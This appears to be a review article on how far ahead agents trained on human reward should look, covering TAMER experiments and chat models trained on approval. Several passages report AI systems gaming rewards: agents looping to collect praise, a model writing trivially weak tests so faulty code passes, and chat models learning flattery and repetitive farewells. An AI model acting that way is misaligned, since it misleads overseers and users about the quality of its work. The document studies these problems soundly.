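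A trainer can see everything and still misjudge a step. When the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, top players at first took it for a blunder. A trainer with two keys would probably have pressed "bad". Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. In Go, a far-sighted learner has a clear advantage because the rules determine who has won. If the final reward is unreliable, a move that nobody understands may be brilliant, or it may exploit a flaw in the reward.

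Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. For a robot that acts every 33 milliseconds, this might mean judging a whole turn or approach instead of a single motor command. For the bread robot, it might mean judging all the kneading at once, after measuring how far the dough stretches.

Before choosing γ = 0, a designer can test whether trainers can judge the steps of a particular task. Several people watch recordings that stop right after an action and rate that action. They then see how the attempt ended and rate the same action again. If the ratings hardly change, the trainers can probably do the credit assignment themselves. If many change from "good" to "bad" or the reverse, the agent needs feedback that arrives after the outcome, and a way to connect that feedback to the step that caused the outcome.

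## Looking ahead in tasks too large to plan in full

The small maze had only 30 cells, so VI-TAMER could update all of them many times before each move. Most tasks are far larger. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment with Infinite Mario, a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. The agent sees a grid of 16 by 21 tiles, each with 14 possible values. That allows about 10^385 different grids, too many for any program to update a value for each one.

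A program that looks ahead in a large task has to choose which states to update. Most methods, including Q-learning, Sarsa(λ) and tree search, concentrate on states that the agent can reach within a few steps. Tree search does this by simulating possible sequences of actions from the agent's current state. This local bias usually saves computation, because the agent mainly needs good estimates for the states it is about to visit. With human reward, however, it can cancel much of the benefit of converting an episodic task to a continuing one.

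### How praise keeps an agent where it has been

Learning programs commonly start with a value of 0 for every state. If most human reward is positive, updates tend to raise values, so the states around the agent soon have higher values than distant states that have not been updated. The agent then stays near them, and they receive still more updates.

Suppose the agent in the continuing corridor already has a correct model of the mild trainer's rewards, +1 for a forward step and −0.5 for a backward one. It is on square 2, γ is 0.99, and its planner has updated only squares 1 and 2:

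| Choice on square 2 | Value with all squares updated | Value with only squares 1 and 2 updated |
|---|---|---|
| Forward to square 3 | 100 | 1 |
| Back to square 1 | 98.5 | 24.6 |

After only two updates of each square, the planner's estimated value is 1.47 for the step back and 1 for the step forward, so the agent turns around. More updates of the same two squares raise the value of the step back to 24.6, but the value of the step forward stays at 1 because square 3 still has its initial value of 0. An agent with γ = 0 would compare only the immediate rewards, 1 for the step forward and −0.5 for the step back, and go forward.

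A coded reward of −1 per step creates the opposite bias. Values fall below 0 wherever the program updates them, so unexplored states look better and the agent visits them.

Another disadvantage of human reward is that a trainer can only judge what the agent does. If the agent never gets near the goal, Ĥ contains no praise for the steps there. Knox and Stone point out the irony that the agent has to reach the goal to learn about the rewards that might have led it there.

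### Tree search in the maze

To measure the effect with live trainers, Knox and Stone replaced the full sweeps of VI-TAMER with tree search and called the result aVI-TAMER. The program repeatedly simulates a path of up to 40 steps from the agent's current cell and updates the value of each action along it. It chooses the simulated actions with Upper Confidence Trees (UCT), a standard rule that tries every action in a cell once and then favors those with a high value or few visits. The program clears its visit counts before each real step because Ĥ may have changed.

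Twenty-six people were recruited for each of three groups, all of which used a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Each session ended after the agent had reached the goal ten times or taken 450 steps.

| | Full sweeps, continuing | Tree search, continuing | Tree search, episodic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers after exclusions | 22 | 19 | 18 |
| Median updates per step | 4,800 | 589 | 1,004 |
| Median steps to the first goal | 70 | 250 | no figure published |
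| Mean steps to the first goal | 93 | 272 | no figure published |

At 800 milliseconds per step, trainers' median wait for the first success was just under a minute with full sweeps and more than three minutes with tree search in the continuing maze. Far fewer agents with tree search reached the goal ten times (p = 0.0001).

The tree search also made fewer updates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of where the updates were made. Knox and Stone doubt that the number of updates mattered much. With four actions per cell, each extra step of exhaustive search multiplies the number of paths by four. A program four times as fast would therefore search less than one step further, and the shortest route to the goal has 19 steps.

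They also replayed four training logs through both planners, so both received the same experience and key presses. They stopped each replay when Ĥ first specified the shortest route. By then, the tree search had left many distant cells at 0, although full sweeps could derive values for them from the same rewards. Four logs is a small sample, but differences in the trainers' behavior cannot explain this result.

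With tree search, the continuing version of the maze had no clear advantage over the episodic one (p > 0.49 for all three main comparisons). It may have helped agents that had completed the shortest route at least once in their first five attempts. Of these, 4 of 11 later got worse in the continuing version, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic version (p = 0.0923). More generous trainers were less successful in the episodic version, but generosity had no significant relationship with success in the continuing one.

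Knox and Stone suspected that the episodic version had an advantage that offset these weaknesses. When every ending is a goal, a trainer can succeed by pressing only the punishment key.

### Mountain car without an end

Mountain car gave a more favorable result. Knox and Stone repeated their experiment with the 19 stored reward models and the same learner, but made the task continuing.

The continuing version was better at every γ from 0.3 upward, by a statistically significant margin that grew from 4.7 steps per attempt at γ = 0.3 to 153.3 at γ = 0.99. The car probably benefited from conditions that the maze agents lacked. The stored models came from sessions in which cars had reached the top, so they included human reward for the whole route. The learner also took some random actions and had 4,000 attempts to practice, whereas a maze session lasted at most 450 steps.

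Even so, the car performed poorly at high values of γ. In the episodic version, it had failed to reach the top within 400 steps with 18 of the 19 models at γ = 0.99. A gain of 153 steps still leaves an average of roughly 230 to 250 steps, more than twice what Sarsa(λ) eventually needed with coded reward. Performance declined steadily as γ rose above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9.

The car did best at γ = 0.7, where it needed 8.4 fewer steps than at γ = 0. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.246), but it is still interesting because the trainers had taught agents with γ = 0, so their rewards should have suited that setting best. However, γ = 0.7 is hardly far-sighted in this task, since each step lasts 150 milliseconds and reward loses half its weight in about 0.3 seconds.

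### A maze with a pit

Knox and Stone also tested tree search in the maze with a pit. Punishment alone no longer works there, so they expected the continuing version to help tree search more than it had in the maze without a pit.

All agents had γ = 0.99. The table gives the number that reached the goal at least ten times in 450 steps, which follows from the published p-values and group sizes:

| Planner | Episodic version | Continuing version |
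|---|---|---|
| Full sweeps | 0 of 16 | 11 of 15 |
| Tree search | 4 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

The prediction about tree search failed. Agents using tree search did somewhat better in the continuing version, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.4401). Knox and Stone suggest that the pit may have helped tree search in both versions as an intermediate destination. An agent that went there collected feedback on cells it would otherwise have missed, and some of that feedback was useful on the way to the goal.

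In the episodic version, the worse planner did better (p = 0.0365). Knox and Stone attribute this to positive circuits. A thorough planner finds and exploits them, while a weak planner may overlook them and finish the task.

This can happen in the episodic corridor with the mild trainer, where finishing from square 4 is worth 1. If the agent plans two steps ahead, stepping back and returning is worth −0.5 + 0.99 = 0.49, so it finishes. If it plans three steps ahead, it can make the round trip and then finish, for a total of 1.47, so it steps back. When it returns to square 4, it makes the same calculation and steps back again.

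This result is suggestive at best. The published comparison of the four groups includes twelve tests, and the other tests for these two groups gave p-values of 0.0615 and 0.5222. A designer also can't rely on weak planning as a safeguard, because a faster computer or a longer session could reveal the loop. If an agent gets worse when it has more time to plan, the designer should suspect the learning objective before the planner.

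### Better starting values

The obvious remedy is to make unexplored states look better. Knox and Stone considered starting Ĥ at a high value, so that the agent expects praise for anything it has not tried, but they warned against setting it too high. The maze has 120 combinations of cell and action, so trying each one would take at least 120 of a session's 450 steps. Many of these steps would be mistakes like those the trainer had already tried to discourage in nearby cells, and the agent would seem unable to learn. They thought that a mildly optimistic starting value might work, or one equal to an estimate of the average reward, but they tested neither.

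Reward centering offers a related way to correct the starting point. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, split the value of a state into two parts:

value = average reward per step/(1 − γ) + relative value of the state

The first part is the same for every state, so it does not help the agent choose, but it can be very large. In their example, an agent goes around a loop of three states and earns 3 points per lap, or an average of 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the three states have values of 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. If the program subtracts the average of 1 from each reward, the values become 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. A state that the program has never updated, and that still has its initial value of 0, then looks about average instead of far worse than the others.

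This would stop the agent from pacing between squares 1 and 2 of the continuing corridor. Its rewards average 0.25 per step, and centering subtracts that average, which turns +1 and −0.5 into +0.75 and −0.75. On square 2, the step forward is now worth 0.75 and the step back about −0.38, so the agent moves on to square 3.

In this example, Ĥ already contained the trainer's reward for the step forward. If the trainer had never judged that step, Ĥ would predict 0 for it, and subtracting 0.25 would make the step look worse than average. A designer who combines centering with a reward model should therefore start Ĥ at the average reward. Centering is safe only in continuing tasks.

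Naik and colleagues found that centering coded rewards led to large improvements, especially when γ was close to 1. In the larger tasks that Wan and colleagues studied, centered programs still got worse as γ approached 1, though much less sharply than uncentered ones. Neither study trained an agent with live praise, so centering is a promising but untested fix for the local-bias problem.

The designer can also move the agent. In simulated-robot tasks without resets, Wan and colleagues found that some learners stayed in a small, unrewarding region although they could have left it. Returning the robot to a starting position with a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 at each step generally improved what they learned. For an agent with a human trainer, it might help more to start some attempts near the goal, so that the trainer could judge steps the agent would otherwise not reach.

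### What the best policy means in a large task

Large tasks raise a problem that better exploration does not solve. The agent cannot store a separate value for every state, so it has to treat similar states alike. Suppose two rooms look the same to the agent. Going left earns 10 points in the first room and nothing in the second, while going right earns nothing in the first and 8 points in the second. No policy available to the agent is best in both rooms.

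With discounting, an optimal policy is usually defined as one that is at least as good as every other policy in every state. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that for continuing tasks this definition generally leaves no best policy among those that such a program can represent. The paper recommends maximizing the average reward per step instead, which weights each room by how often the agent is there and needs no γ.

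Adding up praise would still be unsafe if the agent maximized average reward. With the trainer whose attention fades during each lap of the corridor, the agent would still pace, because pacing earns more per step. A fully myopic agent can't tell the rooms apart either, but its regression problem is still well defined. If it receives the same number of key presses for each action in each room, Ĥ settles at 5 for left and 4 for right.

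### The advice from 2015

Knox and Stone concluded that if a trainer might want to teach a task with a goal, the agent should either learn myopically or experience the task as continuing. They recommended myopic learning for applications, because designers of complex systems probably can't avoid local bias. For research, they recommended far-sighted learning in continuing tasks, which they expected to be most beneficial in the long run.

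The evidence is stronger for learning with γ = 0 than for far-sighted learning. Agents with γ = 0 had already learned Tetris and mountain car from ordinary trainers. The case for far-sighted learning rested on a maze with 30 cells and the hope of finding a suitable planner for larger tasks. Knox and Stone suggested that researchers next try large tasks with separate states and a stored value for each, because failures would be easier to analyze there than in tasks where the program also has to generalize.

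### What later systems did

Later work mostly took other directions. Deep TAMER kept γ at 0. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (Li, Gomez and colleagues, 2019) returned to tree search in the maze. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* reports a large study of TAMER in Infinite Mario. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) combined live human feedback with a task's own reward, and *Pref-GUIDE* builds on that system.

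| System | γ for human reward | Task reward also used for learning | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep TAMER | 0 | no | scores in Bowling |
| Li and colleagues | 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 | no | feedback and steps needed to learn the shortest route |
| *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* | 0 | no | game performance, and how well faces predict key presses |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.99 | yes | scores in Bowling and success rates in two maze games |
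| *Pref-GUIDE* | not stated, probably 0.99 | yes | the same, mainly after human feedback had ended |

In the rows without a task reward, the only experiment with γ above 0 used the 30-cell maze. The systems with γ = 0.99 in larger tasks also learned from a coded reward, so they are not evidence that an agent can look far ahead when it learns from human reward alone.

### A demonstration before the praise

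Li and colleagues addressed the lack of feedback near the goal by having the trainer first steer the robot through the maze once. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward function that would explain the demonstration, and this function became the initial Ĥ. It gave the tree search some information about the whole route before the agent had walked it on its own. The trainer then corrected the agent with human reward as usual.

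One of the researchers trained the agents ten times at each setting, each time until the agent had learned the shortest route. With the demonstration, the agents needed fewer steps and less feedback at every γ, and the improvement was greatest at γ = 0.99. They needed three or four attempts at γ = 0.9 and 0.99, compared with five to eight without the demonstration, and about one fewer attempt at γ = 0 and 0.7. Agents with the demonstration also learned in fewer steps as γ rose.

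This may not solve the local-bias problem in general, because the training was unusual. Between 61% and 82% of the feedback was negative, depending on the setting. When reward is mostly negative, updates tend to lower values, so unexplored states look better than familiar ones. The experiment therefore did not reproduce the generous praise that had probably kept earlier agents near the start. It also did not measure how often training fails, because every session continued until it succeeded. A test with ordinary trainers, a fixed time limit and mostly positive reward would be more informative.

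### Mario and the museum visitors

In Infinite Mario, the designers avoided planning by setting γ to 0. They described each situation by Mario's state and the two most important objects nearby, such as a pit or an enemy. They used the game's points to measure the agent's performance but not to train it.

One of the researchers first trained agents to check that the method worked. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* reports that these agents reached about 120 points in 12 attempts. In published results, a Sarsa agent that learned from the game's points needed about 500 attempts to reach a similar level. A more elaborate version of Sarsa needed about 50 attempts, and after 300 it reached 149.48 points, which is almost optimal. As in Tetris, the fully myopic agents learned quickly but did not achieve the highest score.

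At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 used key presses to train agents for up to 15 minutes each. The researchers told some of them that their facial expressions would also train the agent, but only the key presses did. The researchers then used recordings of 498 participants to build a model that predicted from faces whether key presses were positive or negative. The model was more accurate for people who had been told that their expressions would train the agent. In a simulation, agents could learn from the predicted feedback alone.

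Facial expressions change continuously and take the trainer little effort, so they could help with the main burden of γ = 0, which is having to judge so many steps. Every agent had the same γ, so we cannot tell whether a longer horizon would have worked better.

### Human feedback plus the game's own reward

Zhang and colleagues had trainers rate an agent continuously by moving a mouse over a window as they watched it. The program shifted each rating back by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time, added it to the game's own reward and maximized the discounted sum at γ = 0.99. Meanwhile, a neural network learned to imitate the trainer's ratings. After ten minutes the trainer stopped, and the network supplied the ratings for another ten.

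Fifty people without experience of the tasks trained agents to bowl, to find a treasure in a maze and to catch an opponent in a game of hide-and-seek. In Bowling, all the methods performed similarly. In the two maze games, agents trained by the 15 people who did best on a set of cognitive tests reached success rates up to 30 percent higher than the same learning algorithm without human feedback. They also did up to 50 percent better than a modern version of Deep TAMER with γ = 0. Averaged over all 50 trainers, the advantage over Deep TAMER was still up to 40 percentage points.

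The agents differed in more than γ, so this advantage can't be credited to the higher γ. The Deep TAMER agents did not receive the game's reward, and their trainers gave discrete ratings instead of continuous ones. The published figures also suggest that, in at least one of the maze games, agents learned better from the game's reward alone than from human feedback alone. To isolate γ, a researcher would have to give both agents the same two signals and change only how far ahead they count human reward, as in the comparison of reward shaping and action biasing in mountain car.

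The game's reward may also explain why the agents did not get stuck collecting praise. In both maze games, every step costs 1 point and success earns 10. The ratings range from −1 to 1, according to *Pref-GUIDE*, so even the highest praise only cancels the cost of a step. Suppose a trainer rates every step at 0.8, and the agent can either finish now or wander for 30 steps:

| Reward at γ = 0.99 | Finish now | Wander for 30 steps |
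|---|---|---|
| Human feedback alone | 0.8 | 20.8 |
| Human feedback plus game reward | 9.8 | −5.2 |

Under these rules, no loop can have a positive total, however generous the trainer is. A Bowling game always lasts ten rolls, so the agent cannot prolong it, and the maze games end within 15 seconds. A designer who copies γ = 0.99 from this system but omits the penalty per step would lose the protection against loops with a positive total.

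After the person has left, *Pref-GUIDE* replaces the network that predicts ratings with one that learns from comparisons of ratings given close together in time. In another version, the models of all 50 trainers vote on each comparison, and a final model learns from the share of votes. Training continued without human feedback for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the other games.

Comparisons worked better than predicted ratings in all three games when they came from the 15 trainers who had scored highest on the cognitive tests. With all 50 trainers, comparisons did slightly worse than predicted ratings in the treasure hunt, but the voting version did best in all three games. In both maze games, it also outperformed a detailed reward written by experts. Both systems started from the same saved agents and used the same learning algorithm, so the improvement came from a better reward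 model.

Scores learned from comparisons are determined only up to an added constant, which is a drawback when an agent sums them. If the scores can rise above 1, the per-step penalty no longer guarantees that the agent gains nothing by looping. Before using such a model at γ = 0.99, a designer should therefore limit the scores to the range of the original ratings, or check that no loop has a positive total under the combined reward.

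## Choosing the horizon for chat models trained on human approval

Developers of chat models also have to decide how much later approval should count. In the usual procedure, people compare two replies to the same conversation, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The chat model then learns to write replies that score highly. The score depends only on the reply and the conversation before it, not on anything the user writes afterward. Knox and colleagues point out that this amounts to γ = 0 from one reply to the next, and that the developers of ChatGPT and similar systems never explained the choice. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on one reply at a time is still typical.

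### Tokens, replies and conversations

A chat model writes a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before calling such a model myopic, we have to say what counts as a step:

| One step | What follows it | How far the usual training looks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A token | the next token | to the end of the reply |
| A reply | the user's answer | not at all (γ = 0) |
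| A conversation | the user's next visit, if any | not at all |

During training, every token gets a reward of 0 except the last, which gets the score for the whole reply. With γ = 0 per token, the model would learn nothing about any earlier token. Even with γ = 0.99, the score would have only about 5% of its weight at the first token of a 300-token reply, so γ has to be very close to 1 within a reply. A chat model can therefore learn to build an argument over several paragraphs, yet still get no reward for a reply that leads to a better answer two replies later.

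The comparisons don't help the designer choose γ across replies. Each side of a comparison contains a single reply, so there is no later reward to discount, and the reward model learns the same scores whatever γ the designer chooses. If raters judge a reply by where it will lead, its score already reflects long-run quality, and setting γ = 0 loses nothing. If they judge only how good it looks, training with γ = 0 doesn't reward the model for preparing for the user's next message.

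### A question that pays off later

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. A simulated user asks for a function that splits a text file into words with a particular software library. One model answers immediately, but its code also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words, which the user never requested. After the user objects, the corrected code still removes the common words. Another model first asks which splitting method the user wants and how to handle errors, and its final code passes every test.

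When a language model judged only the first replies for helpfulness, it rated the immediate answer higher than the question. A score based on the next two or three turns strongly favored the question.

Suppose a rater gives the immediate answer 0.8 and its correction 0.3, while the question gets 0.4 and the code that follows gets 1:

| First reply | Approval now | Approval for the next reply | Return at γ = 0 | Return at γ = 0.9 |
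|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.07 |
| Ask a question | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.30 |

Asking is better than answering if γ is above about 0.57. At γ = 0, the rater could get the same result by foreseeing the misunderstanding and rating the question above the answer, as TAMER's designers expected trainers to do.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters often find a complete answer based on a guess more useful than a clarifying question, because they never see the question's benefit. When the researchers asked about "football" without saying which sport they meant, GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one meaning. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by asking raters to judge the same replies before and after seeing how the conversation continued.

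### Scoring a reply by simulated conversations

Wu and colleagues score a reply by simulating what comes after it. A language model plays the user, who has a goal but states it vaguely at first. From each candidate reply, the program continues the conversation three times for up to two more turns and averages the scores of the resulting conversations:

conversation score = task success − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + interactivity

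The task-success term measures, for example, whether the code passes its tests. The middle term penalizes long conversations, with λ setting the penalty per token. Another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. This method replaces approval of separate replies with a score for the whole conversation, so it does more than raise γ.

The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on three kinds of task. They compared it with the original model and with the same model prompted to ask questions. The table shows the version that they trained with online DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies:

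| Measure | Original model | Prompted model | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document (BLEU score) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct answers in mathematics | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Tokens per conversation, documents | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
| Tokens per conversation, programming | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 |
| Tokens per conversation, mathematics | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

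The reported 18.5% average improvement in task performance is relative to the prompted model. In percentage points the gains are small, and the trained model still failed most of the programming and mathematics problems. Its interactivity scores rose much more, but these are weaker evidence because the judge's instructions reward asking relevant questions.

The best evidence for the longer horizon comes from the document task. Wu and colleagues trained several models on the same mix of task success, efficiency and interactivity, and the model trained without simulating any later turns did worse than those trained with one to three simulated turns.

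In another experiment, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants. CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model, although some users complained that it asked for information they had already given. On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model. But it also failed to directly answer about 28% of the unambiguous ones, up from 10%.

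### Judging a question after its answer

Zhang, Knox and Choi look only one exchange ahead. Their program simulates several users who ask the same question but expect different answers. Each user responds to the model's clarifying question, the model answers, and the program checks whether the answer is the one that user expected. The program then picks the initial reply that leads to the expected answer for the most users. If a direct answer ties with a clarifying question, the program picks the direct answer.

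To test these labels, the researchers trained models on the same pairs of clarifying questions but changed how they chose the better one. One method used an existing reward model, trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies. The other used the answers that the simulated users eventually received. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how well the answers match the expected ones, on 1,960 test questions:

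| Base model | Direct answer | Asks, before preference training | Asks, single-reply labels | Asks, later-answer labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Labels based on later answers were better for all three models. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, because these labels also reward exactly what the test measures, while the existing reward model was trained on general preferences.

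The simulated users may exaggerate the benefit of having models ask questions, because they know the answer they expect, whereas a real person usually doesn't. The program discarded user responses that contained the answer, but subtler hints could have remained. Asking improved scores even when the user's original question was unambiguous, as we would expect if the simulated users were giving hints, although the researchers think that asking itself helped the models recover correct answers.

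In both studies, the model still learns from one score per reply, so the learner alone could be described as having γ = 0. The simulation that produces the score accounts for later consequences.

Other researchers change what people judge or what earns a reward. *InterMT* (2025) distinguishes preferences about the current reply from those about an entire conversation. *MUSIC* (2025) points out that standard datasets mostly contain pairs of conversations that differ only in the last turn, and that human comparisons of whole conversations are extremely expensive. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a customer-service task in which each reply is one step, γ is below 1 and only an outcome such as a purchase earns a reward. At γ = 0.9, a purchase after the third reply is worth 0.81 and one after the eighth about 0.48, which gives the model no incentive to prolong the conversation.

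### Longer conversations and courted approval

Summing approval over replies could give a chat model a reason to prolong conversations. If every reply scores 0.5, a conversation that solves the problem in four replies earns 2 points at γ = 1, while one that drags on for ten earns 5. This would be the conversational version of a positive circuit.

The direction of the bias depends on the additive constant in the scores, which comparisons leave undetermined. If every score were 1 lower, the four replies would total −2 and the ten replies −5, which would favor ending the conversation early.

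None of the studies here shows that summing approval made conversations longer as a side effect. Some developers have explicitly aimed for longer conversations. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a chatbot that lengthened conversations by selecting replies likely to keep the user talking. In *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026) reward each reply for a simulated user's willingness to continue and also count rewards from later turns. They warn that a model may prolong a conversation with repetitive questions without improving its content. But their program averages the later rewards instead of summing them, and longer interaction is one of their aims, so their work doesn't test for the side effect either.

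There is evidence that models seek approval over several turns. Baldo and colleagues trained a counseling model in conversations with a simulated patient, rewarding it with the average reward-model score over up to four of its replies. Because they used an average and capped the number of replies, the model couldn't raise its reward just by prolonging the conversation. The score kept rising while performance on a separate counseling benchmark first improved and then declined. The habits they identified included unearned praise and asking several questions in one reply. Much the same happened when they trained on single replies, so the longer horizon didn't cause the problem or fix it.

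Training a chat model for approval can even shorten conversations. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained chat models at Meta partly on the predicted chance that a user would react to a reply with a heart. The version most strongly optimized for hearts received 28% more of them in a live test. But people often use hearts to end a conversation warmly, and heavy optimization led to repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The heart reward applied to each reply separately, so training did not penalize the model if the user then left.

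Researchers could test for the side effect by training three copies of a model with the same reward model. The first would learn from single scores, the second from their average over a conversation and the third from their sum. If only the third copy's conversations grew longer without solving more problems, summing would be the likely cause.

### The safety case for a short horizon

Farquhar and colleagues keep the horizon short to prevent multi-step plans that earn reward in ways overseers would reject. In one experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning taught a model to write tests so simple that faulty code could pass them. The γ = 0 version earned less reward but wrote better code. However, a short horizon also rules out good strategies that overseers fail to recognize, like AlphaGo's Move 37.

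In early 2025, they considered this drawback too serious for the systems of the time. A short horizon also does not reduce flattery or farewells that win approval within a single reply.

A designer who adopts γ = 0 for safety should not use simulated conversations like CollabLLM's to produce the approval scores. Farquhar and colleagues warn that scoring an action by letting the model finish the task in a simulator creates much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. Judging a chat model's horizon therefore requires knowing how the developers obtained the scores as well as which γ they used.

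### Where the comparison with TAMER ends

Unlike TAMER's trainers, the people who compare replies for a reward model usually finish before the chat model trains on it, so they can't punish a bad habit as it develops. In this respect the reward model resembles the 19 stored models from mountain car. Developers can collect new judgments and retrain it, but this may not be enough. When Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons aimed at the habits they had found, scores from the new reward model again rose while the quality of replies fell, mostly because of different habits.

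Unlike a TAMER agent, which compares its four moves in the maze, a chat model can't compare every possible reply, so it learns a policy that generates replies likely to be good. It also starts with broad knowledge of how conversations work, learned from its training text. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a prompt alone made the original model ask more questions, without any reward for later turns. So a chat model trained at γ = 0 across replies won't necessarily behave as if the conversation ended with its next reply.

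Making the task continuing, which helped in the maze, is also harder for chat models. It would mean counting approval from the same user's next conversation, so that finishing a task would not cut off all future reward. None of these studies tried this with summed approval. The next conversation may be days away, and Han and colleagues caution that modeling whether users come back is much harder than modeling whether they will like a particular reply.
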